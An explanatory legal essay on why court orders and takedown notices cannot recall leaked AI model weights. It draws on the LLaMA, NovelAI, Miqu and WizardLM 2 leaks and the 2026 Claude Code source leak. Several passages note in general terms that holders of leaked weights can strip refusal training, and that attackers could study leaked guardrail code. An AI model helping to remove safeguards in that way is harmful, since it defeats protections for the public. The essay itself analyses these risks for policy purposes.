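# Why the law cannot recall leaked model weights, and what that means for dangerous AI models

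## Model weights, leaks and the remedies a court can give

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model. A leak is any release of weights or software code that the owner did not authorise, whether a thief took the files, a licensee broke the licence terms or an employee published the files by mistake. A court can make the people responsible pay or order them to stop, and prosecutors can seek prison terms, but these remedies cannot recall the files once enough strangers hold copies. A leaked film or program mostly harms its owner, but a leaked model that could give serious help to someone planning a biological attack or a major cyberattack could harm many other people. The EU and some US states have begun to impose security duties that apply before anything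 leaks.

### What a copy contains

During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text (or images, or sound) through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, so that the model's predictions improve. The weights are those numbers at the end of the process. To use the model, a computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's input into numbers, and calculates the output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Running the model this way doesn't involve the developer. An exact copy of the file produces the same arithmetic as the original, so anyone who has a copy has the same model as the owner.

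Most of the cost of a model comes from producing its weights. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights avoids that expense and needs only two other things to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, which a capable engineer might infer from the structure of the weights.

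Most people use hosted models, which they reach over a network while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls this gives the developer: monitoring, rate limits, revoking a user's access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. These controls work because each request passes through the developer's computers, so they have no effect on a downloaded copy run elsewhere. Whoever holds that copy can remove the refusal training, retrain the model for another purpose or pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

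Developers sometimes deliberately give up the ability to recall a model by publishing its weights, which makes it an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with a hosted model that its developer could roll back after outside evaluators found excessive sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point about published weights generally, and concludes that any steps a developer takes to manage risk must come before release.

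A leak puts copies in the same position as an open release does, but without the preparation. A developer planning an open release can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or test what happens when someone retrains the model for harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that stolen weights could lack any such mitigation, and that closed models are on average more capable than open ones. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

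### The arithmetic of copying

The size of a weight file is the number of parameters (the individual numbers) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 65 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 130 gigabytes, or 1,040 gigabits. A fast home connection of 1 gigabit per second can transfer that in about 17 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters at 1 byte each takes up 1 terabyte, which the same connection can transfer in about 2.2 hours. Holders can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, a technique called quantization. At half a byte per parameter, the 65-billion-parameter model takes up 32.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

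The large size of frontier model weights helps a developer protect them while there is only one place to watch. RAND expects it to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, because a security team can look for a terabyte leaving a data centre. After a leak, strangers send the weights to each other over networks the developer doesn't own, so its security team can't watch for those transfers.

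Suppose 5,000 copies exist and lawyers, hosts and police eliminate 99% of them. That would be an extraordinary success for law enforcement, but 50 copies would remain, and one is enough for the model to spread again. If everyone who has a copy passes one to a new person each day, there will be more than 5,000 again within a week.

Complete removal is demanding. If each copy independently has a 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance that all 5,000 are destroyed is 0.99 raised to the power 5,000, or roughly 1.5 in 10²². For even odds of destroying them all, each copy would need about a 99.986% chance of destruction. Independence is also a generous assumption. A hosting site can remove hundreds of public copies with one decision, but that decision doesn't affect a copy on a disk in someone's drawer.

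### What the remedies do

A legal remedy can have four effects that are easy to confuse. Compensation pays the owner. Deterrence makes other people less willing to leak, copy or use the material. Suppression makes leaked material harder to find, host or use, though copies remain. Recall means getting back or destroying every copy, so that the people who obtained the capability no longer have it. The table sorts the main remedies under US law by these effects.

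| Remedy | Whom it binds | What it needs | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | The defendant who wrongly took, disclosed or used the material | A known defendant, a court with power over that person, and assets to collect | Compensates; deters people who have something to lose |
| Injunction | The parties, their agents and employees, and others acting in concert with them, once they have notice | A defendant the court can reach and punish for disobedience | Suppresses; amounts to recall only if the people bound hold every copy and give them all up |
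| Seizure without notice (Defend Trade Secrets Act) | The person holding the property | Proof of who has it, a location as precise as circumstances allow, and evidence that an ordinary order would fail | Removes the copies seized |
| Takedown notice | Nobody directly; a host that ignores it risks copyright liability | A copyright claim, the address of the material, and a host that fears US law | Suppresses |
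| Order to delete | The party named in it | A known holder, a court or agency with power over it, and some means of checking | Removes that holder's copies, if the holder obeys |
| Criminal penalty | The convicted offender | An identified suspect, proof to the criminal standard, and custody | Punishes and deters |

Nearly every remedy in the table depends on knowing who someone is. The takedown notice is a partial exception, because the owner needs to find only the host, not the person who uploaded the file. However, a notice affects only the copies on that host.

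Courts have long been barred from issuing injunctions that bind everyone. Judge Learned Hand (1930) applied this limit in *Alemite Mfg. Corporation v. Staff*. John Staff was under an order to stop infringing a patent. His salesman, Joseph Staff, left to set up his own business and infringed the same patent, and a trial judge fined Joseph for contempt of the order against John. The appeals court reversed. Hand wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large", however broadly it words the decree, and can punish an outsider only for helping a defendant do what the order forbids. He thought it unfair to bind a stranger to the case, who has had no chance to argue it. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, sets much the same limit today and adds that nobody is bound without actual notice.

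When someone obtained a leaked file matters as much as who they are. A dispute over a book called *The Joy of Trek* is a reasonable analogy. According to LexPlug's brief of *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc*, the publisher had shipped nearly 6,000 copies to independent distributors and retailers before the court issued its injunction. Those buyers owned the books from delivery, so reselling them was their own act and the injunction didn't bind them. Someone who downloaded a leaked file before an injunction, and has no connection with the leaker, seems to be in a similar position. The owner could in principle bring a new suit against each such person, but they may be harder to identify and find than booksellers.

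When lawyers don't know a defendant's name, they can sue a "Doe" defendant and work through the companies that serve that person. In one such case, *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1*, the plaintiffs wanted the injunction to cover any service provider with notice that held their works on a defendant's behalf. Liman (2020) observed that if such providers already count as persons in active concert, the extra words add nothing. Hand had made the same point ninety years earlier, that drafting can't widen the set of people an order binds. But when an order does bind a provider, it can take down the files of someone who hasn't been identified.

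Seizure is the remedy closest to physically taking a secret back. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lets a judge order one on the owner's application alone, before the other side hears of it, but only in extraordinary circumstances. Federal officers carry out the order, the court keeps the storage device off any network, and a hearing normally follows within seven days. The judge must first make eight findings, including that the target would evade an ordinary order, that the target has "actual possession" of the secret, and that the target or an associate would hide or destroy the material if warned. The application must also identify, as far as is reasonable, where the material is. This procedure suits a case against a departing engineer with a hard drive, but it is nearly useless against 5,000 unknown downloaders. Its stated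 purpose, to prevent a secret's propagation or dissemination, implies that it was never meant for them. Judges seldom used it at first, even in the easier cases. *Ex Parte Seizure Orders Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017), from the law blog Five Minute Law, found that most courts asked for a seizure in the Act's first year thought an ordinary restraining order would do.

Damages are more straightforward. Under the same Act, an owner can recover its actual loss plus any gain to the wrongdoer not counted in that loss. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, a judge can raise the award to as much as three times that amount. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have. The chapter also covers conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed an act furthering the offence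 inside the United States. A foreign downloader with no link to the leak may well fall outside that, and an owner cannot collect damages from someone with no assets.

Trade-secret law also protects information only while it is secret. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Com* (1995), a Scientology organisation sued a critic, Dennis Erlich, for posting its confidential texts to an internet newsgroup. Erlich answered that other people had anonymously posted some of them before he did. The federal court for the Northern District of California accepted that those earlier posters had probably got the texts improperly, but held that their postings had still ended the secrecy of those works. The judge was plainly unhappy that an anonymous or penniless poster could destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to hold liable, and wrote that once a secret is out, "there is no retrieving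 it". Trade-secret claims against later recipients therefore weaken as the number of recipients grows, although the original wrongdoer cannot use his own postings as a defence.

The organisation still got some relief under copyright, which doesn't depend on secrecy. The court ordered Erlich to stop copying most of the works beyond what fair use allows, but refused to have his computer seized. Copyright is a less certain protection for weights, because it is unsettled whether a file of machine-learned numbers qualifies for it.

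Deletion orders work best against a single organisation that can be located and has a reputation to protect. In *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Justin Pierce and Brandon Phemester of the law firm Venable give the example of *FTC v. Everalbum*, in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete improperly obtained biometric data and the AI models it had trained on that data. Their article is about secrets that employees paste into AI tools, so it applies only partly to leaked weights. They also say that a prompt takedown request can limit further spread and preserve the owner's legal claims but rarely restores confidentiality, which is roughly what one would expect with leaked weights.

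### The argument against recall

The claim that law cannot recall leaked weights rests on three premises:

1. Recalling leaked weights requires reaching every holder of a copy.
2. Legal orders reach only identified holders, and the people who act with them or store files for them.
3. Circulation creates holders whom nobody has identified.
4. **Therefore:** legal orders cannot recall weights that are in circulation.

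This argument is valid but perhaps too easy, because its third premise is true by definition if "circulation" means that copies are held by people who cannot all be identified and who can each make more. The more useful question is how often and how quickly leaks reach that state. An owner who learns that one former employee has the weights on one drive can still hope to recall them. Brief exposure does not necessarily defeat the owner's claim either. The *Netcom* court declined to assume that texts had become generally known merely because they had been in an open court file for a time. In a real leak, the key facts are how many people had copies when the first court order arrived and whether anyone could list them.

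The second premise is the most open to challenge. A court has some indirect power over people it can't name, through hosts and network companies, and fear of prosecution may lead an unidentified holder to delete a copy without a court order. But neither works against a holder who keeps the file offline and isn't afraid of prosecution. A clear counterexample would be a case where legal action alone made material unavailable after copies had spread among strangers.

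The law can still help after a leak. Bengio and colleagues state that released weights cannot be recalled, but they also report that removal by sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users. How much removal helps depends on who still has copies. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of attempting something terrible. With 5,000 holders, the chance of at least one attempt is over 99%, and with 50 it is about 5%. But this calculation assumes that the 50 are a random sample of the original holders, and they probably aren't. People who want the model badly enough to misuse it are also more likely to have saved a private copy early. We would expect about five would-be attackers among the original 5,000, and if all five are among the remaining 50, removing the other 4,950 copies hasn't stopped any of them.

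## Takedown notices against leaked weights: LLaMA in 2023

In March 2023, Meta tried to remove its leaked LLaMA models from the internet, mainly by sending takedown notices. The company had money and lawyers, and it started within about a week of the leak. The notices removed copies and links from the sites where most people would look first, but they had no effect on the file-sharing network that had first spread the weights.

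### From release to takedown

LLaMA was a family of four language models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. On 24 February 2023 Meta began offering them under a noncommercial licence to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Meta vetted applicants case by case, but those it approved downloaded the weights to their own machines, so Meta's control over the model depended on all of them keeping the files private.

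On 3 March someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, through which anyone could download the whole set. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the official one and said they matched. Meta wouldn't discuss where the leak came from. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a company statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which does not deny the leak. The model was soon available through several torrents, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* noted that somebody had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own page on the code-hosting site GitHub.

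Meta was sending takedown requests by the following week. On Hugging Face, a member of staff posting as osanseviero, in *Legal issue(s)*, told a user that Meta had asked for the removal of his page, that the site was investigating, and that both sides were welcome to comment in public. Vice reported that the flagged repository was offline and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had warned users against uploading LLaMA weights. (Vice attributes the notice to GitHub, but the wording is the same as in the Hugging Face post, so it seems to have mixed up the two sites.)

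On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which named a single repository, or project folder, called llama-dl. It belonged to Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who was helping to distribute the model. The notice also stated that all or most of the repository's forks, or copies made by other GitHub users, infringed to the same extent. Because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories the next day. Applying a notice to a whole network removes copies efficiently, but it can also remove non-infringing ones, as happened after Claude Code's source code leaked in 2026.

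The llama-dl repository may not have contained any weights. The "dl" probably stands for download, and Meta complained in its notice of "facilitating the downloading" as well as hosting. If the repository only helped people download the files from somewhere else, GitHub removed 403 convenient ways to get the model but deleted no copies of it.

Seventeen days passed between the 4chan post and Meta's notice to GitHub. The four models together take up about 236 gigabytes, so one person uploading continuously at 1 gigabit per second could have shared nearly 800 complete sets in that time. Most home connections upload more slowly, but people downloading a torrent also do much of the uploading.

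### How a notice works, and why a torrent has no host

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a host doesn't owe damages for what its users upload, provided that (among other conditions) it acts promptly when a copyright owner complains. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The owner or its agent sends the host a notice that identifies the copyrighted work and the address of the offending material. The sender declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swears under penalty of perjury to be acting for the owner.
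2. The host disables the material and tells the user who posted it. It doesn't have to work out whether the owner is right.
3. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, which must say so under penalty of perjury, give a name and address, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
4. The host then waits to see whether the owner sues. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* gives the owner 10 to 14 days, after which the site restores the material.

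Sending a takedown notice is easier than contesting one. Meta's notice is about a page long, a contractor, OpSec Online, signed it, and no judge had to read it. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* asks mainly that complaints be as specific as possible. But to file a counter-notice, an anonymous uploader must give their real name to a company that can afford to sue. Few people would probably do that for a model they could keep on their own disk anyway.

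A torrent has nobody to carry out the second step. The uploader's software cuts the file into small pieces and calculates a short fingerprint for each one. The link that people share contains enough information to look up those fingerprints. A downloader's program joins the swarm, which is the group of computers sharing the file at that moment. It fetches pieces from many of them at once, checks each piece against its fingerprint, and starts passing pieces on before its own download has finished. No company stores the file for the swarm, and internet providers carry the traffic without keeping anything they could delete. An owner can ask websites to remove the link, but the link is a line of text that anyone can paste into a chat.

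Members of a BitTorrent swarm aren't anonymous, because their computers need each other's network addresses to exchange pieces of a file. An owner can join the swarm, record the addresses and ask a court to make the internet providers name the subscribers, as film companies have done for years. This can produce settlements and deter people, but the list includes only those who were sharing while the owner was watching. It would omit someone who downloaded LLaMA on 3 March and disconnected that evening, before the owner started watching.

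### Whether copyright protects weights

In its notice, Meta assumed that LLaMA was a copyrighted work. The notice identified the work by name, with a link to a company blog post, and didn't distinguish the weights from the accompanying software. Copyright protects ordinary software code, but whether it protects weights is much more doubtful.

US copyright protects original expression by a human author and doesn't extend to processes or methods of operation. A training program calculated the individual numbers in LLaMA without anyone at Meta choosing them, and their purpose is to make a computation work. Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that developers probably don't own their models' weights or outputs.

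The best argument that model weights have a human author is that people select the training data, design the architecture and adjust the settings. Photographers similarly get copyright for choosing the subject, the angle and the light, even though they don't choose each dot in the picture. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether a trainer's choices of data, algorithms and parameters are enough for authorship. One problem with the photograph analogy is that the same choices with a different random starting point would produce a different set of numbers, and nobody could recognise the author's choices by looking at either set. But courts haven't settled the matter, and a judge might care more about the effort of selection than about the numbers.

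People often confuse the question of whether a developer holds copyright in its weights with the question of whether the weights are a copy of the books and articles in the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that the statute doesn't settle the second question either, though a work could count as "fixed" in weights if someone can reliably reproduce it from them. In a lawsuit that authors brought against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria called a related theory, that the LLaMA models are themselves an adaptation of the plaintiffs' books, "nonsensical" (quoted in Willison 2023). A ruling like that protects a developer from authors' claims, but it doesn't give the developer copyright in the weights.

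Meta's licence could not take the place of copyright here. It could support a claim against the approved researcher who broke its terms, if Meta could identify that person, but someone who got the files from a torrent had never agreed to the licence. Henderson and Lemley note more generally that terms of service bind only people who deal with the company, and that some courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. They advise developers to rely more on technical measures, and legislatures to specify which uses of AI are unlawful instead of leaving that to private terms.

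This doubt made little practical difference in March 2023, because GitHub complied without a court deciding whether Meta owned anything. It would matter if a determined user with a lawyer sent a counter-notice. The developer would then have to sue to keep the files down, and if it lost, every later notice about weights would be weaker. A host could still remove a dangerous model under its own rules, but that would be the host's choice.

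### What the notices achieved

The notices made LLaMA harder to find. Anyone searching GitHub after 21 March would no longer have found llama-dl or its forks, and Delangue's warning presumably discouraged some people from putting new copies on Hugging Face. Without those two sites, casual users probably had to learn to use torrents or give up. Without download counts from before and after the notices, it is hard to say how many gave up.

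Meta's claims also seem to have influenced people who wanted to stay on good terms with it. Stanford researchers had built a model called Alpaca from LLaMA, with access Meta had approved. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that they withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. The article adds that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked files.

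The torrents continued. In a letter to Meta three months after the leak, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal described the full model as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Hawley's office, 2023).

Running the model also got easier. Just after the leak, Stella Biderman of the research lab EleutherAI told The Verge that computing power would be the "number one constraint", because most people didn't own hardware that could run the largest version. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how one person soon ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter one on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for the full 130-gigabyte model, so the first user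 had presumably quantized it. Takedown notices can't stop such progress, which makes every copy already in circulation more useful.

Some of what people built with LLaMA came from authorised downloads rather than the leak. Alfredo Ortega turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot, nicknamed BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech, and he said that his copy was legitimate. Presser, who posts on GitHub as shawwn, has said that he downloaded LLaMA from Facebook and not from 4chan. Alpaca used approved access. The leak did give the model to people whom Meta hadn't approved, including 4chan users who claimed to be running it at home. But many researchers had approved copies, so it is less clear to me than the usual account suggests how much of the later tinkering would have happened without the leak.

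### Meta's change of course

In a letter dated 6 June 2023, the senators asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nine questions and requested answers by 15 June. Several concerned the period before the leak: what risk assessments Meta had done, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and what safeguards it had used to keep the model from spreading. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered giving access through a hosted service instead, and what it had done since the leak to limit the damage. They requested copies of any takedown notices or cease-and-desist letters. They thought Meta "should have known" the model would spread, given how little protected it.

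No written answer from Meta seems to have become public. Zuckerberg declined to comment for VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but he told a company meeting that week that Meta remained committed to open science. Seven weeks later, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal recalled the letter without mentioning a reply. By then Meta had released a second version of the model, which he said came with more documentation of its safety work.

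From July 2023, anyone could download that second version, Llama 2, from Meta free of charge, subject to a licence. VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* had reported the plan in June. The leak may have had little to do with the decision, since Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) had reported within a week of the 4chan post that Meta would continue its open research. After the release, it would have made little commercial sense for Meta to spend money hunting down old copies of LLaMA.

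Copies of LLaMA that survived past July 2023 are weak evidence about the power of takedown notices, because by then Meta no longer had much reason to send any. The fair test is the period from March to July, when Meta had still chosen not to publish the weights, and the notices failed to recall them. But Meta could have done much more than send notices for a short time. It could have pursued people in the swarm or sued whoever leaked the files, and there is no public sign that it did either. A more determined owner might have suppressed more copies, though I don't see how it could have recalled the weights.

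Meta hasn't given up legal control over its open models. Henderson and Lemley quote a term in the Llama 2 licence that forbids using the model or its output to improve other large language models. More recently, a project called Heretic reportedly removed its altered versions of Llama models after a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf. This account comes from Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which only summarises a Reddit post, so it deserves some caution. According to the summary, the project was also setting up mirrors elsewhere and working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider.

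Neither LLaMA nor any of the three models described below could give serious help with a mass-casualty or large-scale attack. The senators were worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that he didn't consider the release an unacceptable risk. He thought it had made little difference to the spread of language models, because a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates had since published a better one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that an uncontrolled release is "entirely out of your hands", but he too considered the risks of the open models released by then "relatively limited". A leaked frontier model might have no open equivalent. If it could help someone build a weapon, hosts and prosecutors would presumably try harder to suppress it, and some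 of the people holding copies would try harder to keep them.

### Three other leaks

In October 2022, an intruder took source code and image models from NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written stories and anime-style pictures, and the files soon spread by torrent. NovelAI had a more direct commercial reason than Meta to want its models back, because it was selling access to them. Hobbyists kept using the leaked weights anyway, and merged them with the weights of other image models. The simplest way to merge two models is to take a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers. Several popular anime models are widely believed to descend from the leak through merging. Merging complicates takedown notices because the new file is identical to neither parent. An automatic search for exact copies would miss it, and the owner would have to show where the numbers came from.

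In January 2024, an anonymous account posted a model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face under the name "Miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older model. He reportedly asked the uploader for attribution and didn't demand removal. If that's right, Miqu is no evidence that takedown notices fail, since Mistral didn't send one. But the case does point to a problem with relying on owners to suppress leaks, because a company may stop caring about a leaked model once it has a better one to sell, even if strangers could still do harm with the old one. This hardly mattered with Miqu, but a copyright owner has no duty to send notices even when the leaked model is dangerous.

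In April 2024 Microsoft researchers openly released WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, and concludes that it can effectively never be removed from the internet. Microsoft's legal position was probably worse than Meta's, because open models usually come with a licence that lets recipients pass them on, and an owner who has granted one can't easily call the copies infringing. Acting faster wouldn't have helped much either, because those people had their copies before Microsoft decided to withdraw the model.

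## Takedown notices against leaked source code: Claude Code in 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming assistant. The leak exposed the software around the model, but not the model's weights. *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) calls this software a "harness", which handles the user's prompts and connects the model to data and tools. Anyone using the harness still needed a model, and Claude remained hosted under Anthropic's control.

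The case still matters for weights, because Anthropic tried to recall its material under better conditions than Meta had with LLaMA. Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice on the day of the leak, and GitHub cooperated at once. Meta took 17 days to send GitHub a notice. Anthropic also had a strong commercial motive. The product was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak*.

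### The leak and the notice

Programmers install Claude Code from npm, a public registry of software packages, in a compressed form that people can't easily read. A source map is a debugging file that links compressed code to the original, and it can contain the whole original. The security company Trend Micro explains that Anthropic's build tool produced source maps by default and that nobody had excluded them from the package. Version 2.1.88 therefore included a 59.8-megabyte source map, from which anyone could reconstruct about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code.

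Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, quickly spotted the file, and a post on X that claimed to link to the code drew more than 30 million views. Copies spread across GitHub within hours. The file was tiny compared with a set of model weights. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about half a second, compared with 17 minutes for the largest LLaMA model. Anthropic withdrew the faulty package, but that only stopped new downloads from npm.

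Anthropic's notice reached GitHub that evening and listed the repository nirholas/claude-code and 96 of its forks. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, quoting by way of PCMag, reports that GitHub then disabled an "entire network of 8.1K repositories." Within hours, Anthropic had narrowed its request to the repository and forks it had listed, and GitHub restored the rest.

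Some accounts wrongly describe this as 8,100 separate notices. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) makes the mistake in its headline, though it later refers correctly to 8,100 repositories. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* repeats the mistake. The count can't be right, because by Jenkins's own figures GitHub processed only 2,661 notices in all of 2025, affecting about 47,000 repositories, or nearly 18 per notice.

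### How the notice hit lawful projects

In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub said it wouldn't disable forks unless a notice included them. Its *DMCA takedown policy* explains that forks belong to different users, who may have changed them substantially or have a right to use the code. But the policy makes an exception for large networks of forks, and GitHub applied it to llama-dl in 2023. To use the exception, a copyright owner must swear that they reviewed a representative number of forks before claiming that all or most of them infringe. Anthropic made that claim in its notice.

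GitHub groups repositories into a network by their forking history, regardless of content. Anthropic already had a public Claude Code repository, which users were free to fork. The French article *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, the repository in the notice belonged to the same network as this official one. A statement about copies of the leak therefore applied to thousands of forks that people had made with Anthropic's permission.

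PiunikaWeb (2026) names several of the developers affected. Danila Poyarkov had only forked the public repository. Daniel San's fork contained only skills (instruction files for the assistant), examples and documentation. Another developer, Theo, had only proposed an edit to a skill. The technology writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown illegal and an abuse of the DMCA. The statute makes a sender liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes, but an honest mistake probably doesn't meet that standard. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said the result was unintentional, and that his colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake".

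The 97 repositories that stayed offline were about 1.2% of those GitHub had disabled. Some of the other 98.8% may also have contained leaked code that Anthropic hadn't listed, in which case the correction put those copies back online. An owner who lists each copy spares innocent users but misses copies that people make while the list is being written. Disabling the whole network catches those copies but also takes down every other repository in it. GitHub could have compared the contents of the forks instead, but its stated policy is not to investigate them independently.

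A larger case from that November suggests broad notices can work better when the forks really are alike. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a notice about four files in a tool that unlocked paid features of a gaming app. GitHub applied it to 102,000 repositories, the largest such takedown Van der Sar could find. The tool's developer had told users to build their own copy in a fork, so most forks probably did contain the disputed files. The developer removed those files from the main project, then stopped maintaining it and directed users to a program that doesn't advertise any unlocking. The notice seems to have changed the behaviour of a developer who could be found, as Meta's claims changed that of the Stanford researchers who withheld Alpaca.

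Anthropic's notice had a more modest effect. PiunikaWeb reported that the leaked files were harder to find afterwards, but the French article says several copies were still easy to reach on GitHub and others had appeared on Codeberg, a German code host it describes as outside the direct reach of the DMCA. Copyright law still applies to Codeberg, and hosts in the EU also have to deal with notices about illegal content, but Anthropic would have had to send it a new notice under different rules.

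### Rewriting the program with AI

Before GitHub had processed the notice, a South Korean developer called Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python instead of the original TypeScript. Jin published the result as Claw-Code before sunrise, and it gained 100,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, within a day. In a summary on Slashdot (2026), the programmer behind an AI rewrite says the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. Jenkins adds that xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, gave Jin free use of its Grok model, which Jin said had greatly helped.

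Whether a rewrite like this infringes is disputed, because copyright covers a program's expression but not its function. Ball says that working out how someone else's code operates and writing something similar is generally allowed. The lawyer Diego Freire is more cautious, pointing out in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (2026) that a translation into another programming language can be a derivative work, which needs the owner's permission, if it carries over protected expression. In limited circumstances, protected expression can include a program's structure as well as its literal lines.

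Software companies reduce this risk with a clean room. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and another team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which Jenkins cites, programmers who hadn't seen the disputed code wrote a replacement for Altai, and an appeals court held that the replacement didn't infringe. Claw-Code had no obvious separation between teams. Jenkins thinks it is probably a derivative work, though that is hard to judge without comparing the two programs directly. According to the project, independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it.

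Anthropic's position is somewhat weaker because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and copyright requires a human author. The same requirement is a problem for claims over weights. Freire argues that Anthropic could still own whatever its engineers contributed by selecting, arranging and revising the model's output. If he is right, much of what Anthropic owns may be the program's organisation, which a rewrite is more likely to keep than any particular line of code. But a court might decide that the organisation is merely functional and therefore unprotected, which would leave Anthropic with very little to enforce against Jin.

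When Jenkins wrote on 30 April, Claw-Code was still online and no court had ruled on it. Ball suggests that Anthropic may not want to pursue AI-related copyright cases aggressively, since it had recently argued for a narrower view of copyright when authors sued it for training on their books.

Even if Anthropic had clearly won against Claw-Code, competitors would have kept what they learned from reading the original code. It showed how Claude Code selects the information it gives the model, and it contained features that Anthropic hadn't released. Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* reports the view that every competitor had received a free engineering education. The security firm Tanium warned that attackers could study how the tool's guardrails work. Anthropic can change the guardrails in later versions and can still refuse access to Claude. A developer whose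 weights have leaked can't change the guardrails in the leaked copy or refuse access to it.

### Altered copies of weights

A programmer can read code, see what it is for and write different code that does the same job, as Jin did with Claude Code. Nobody can do this with weights, because nobody can read them that way. The closest equivalent is distillation, or training a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one. This produces new weights, but it can take a lot of computing, and the imitation may well be worse than the original.

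Someone can more easily turn leaked weights into a file that no longer matches the original by merging, quantizing or fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples). People mostly do this to make a model more useful rather than to hide it, but a search for exact copies will miss the results, as with the merged NovelAI models.

In such a search, the host calculates a fingerprint of each upload, as torrent software does for each piece of a file, and compares it with the fingerprints of banned files. This takes little computation, almost never flags the wrong file, and doesn't require the host to have a copy of the banned model. But changing one number out of 65 billion produces a completely different fingerprint, even though the model would behave practically the same.

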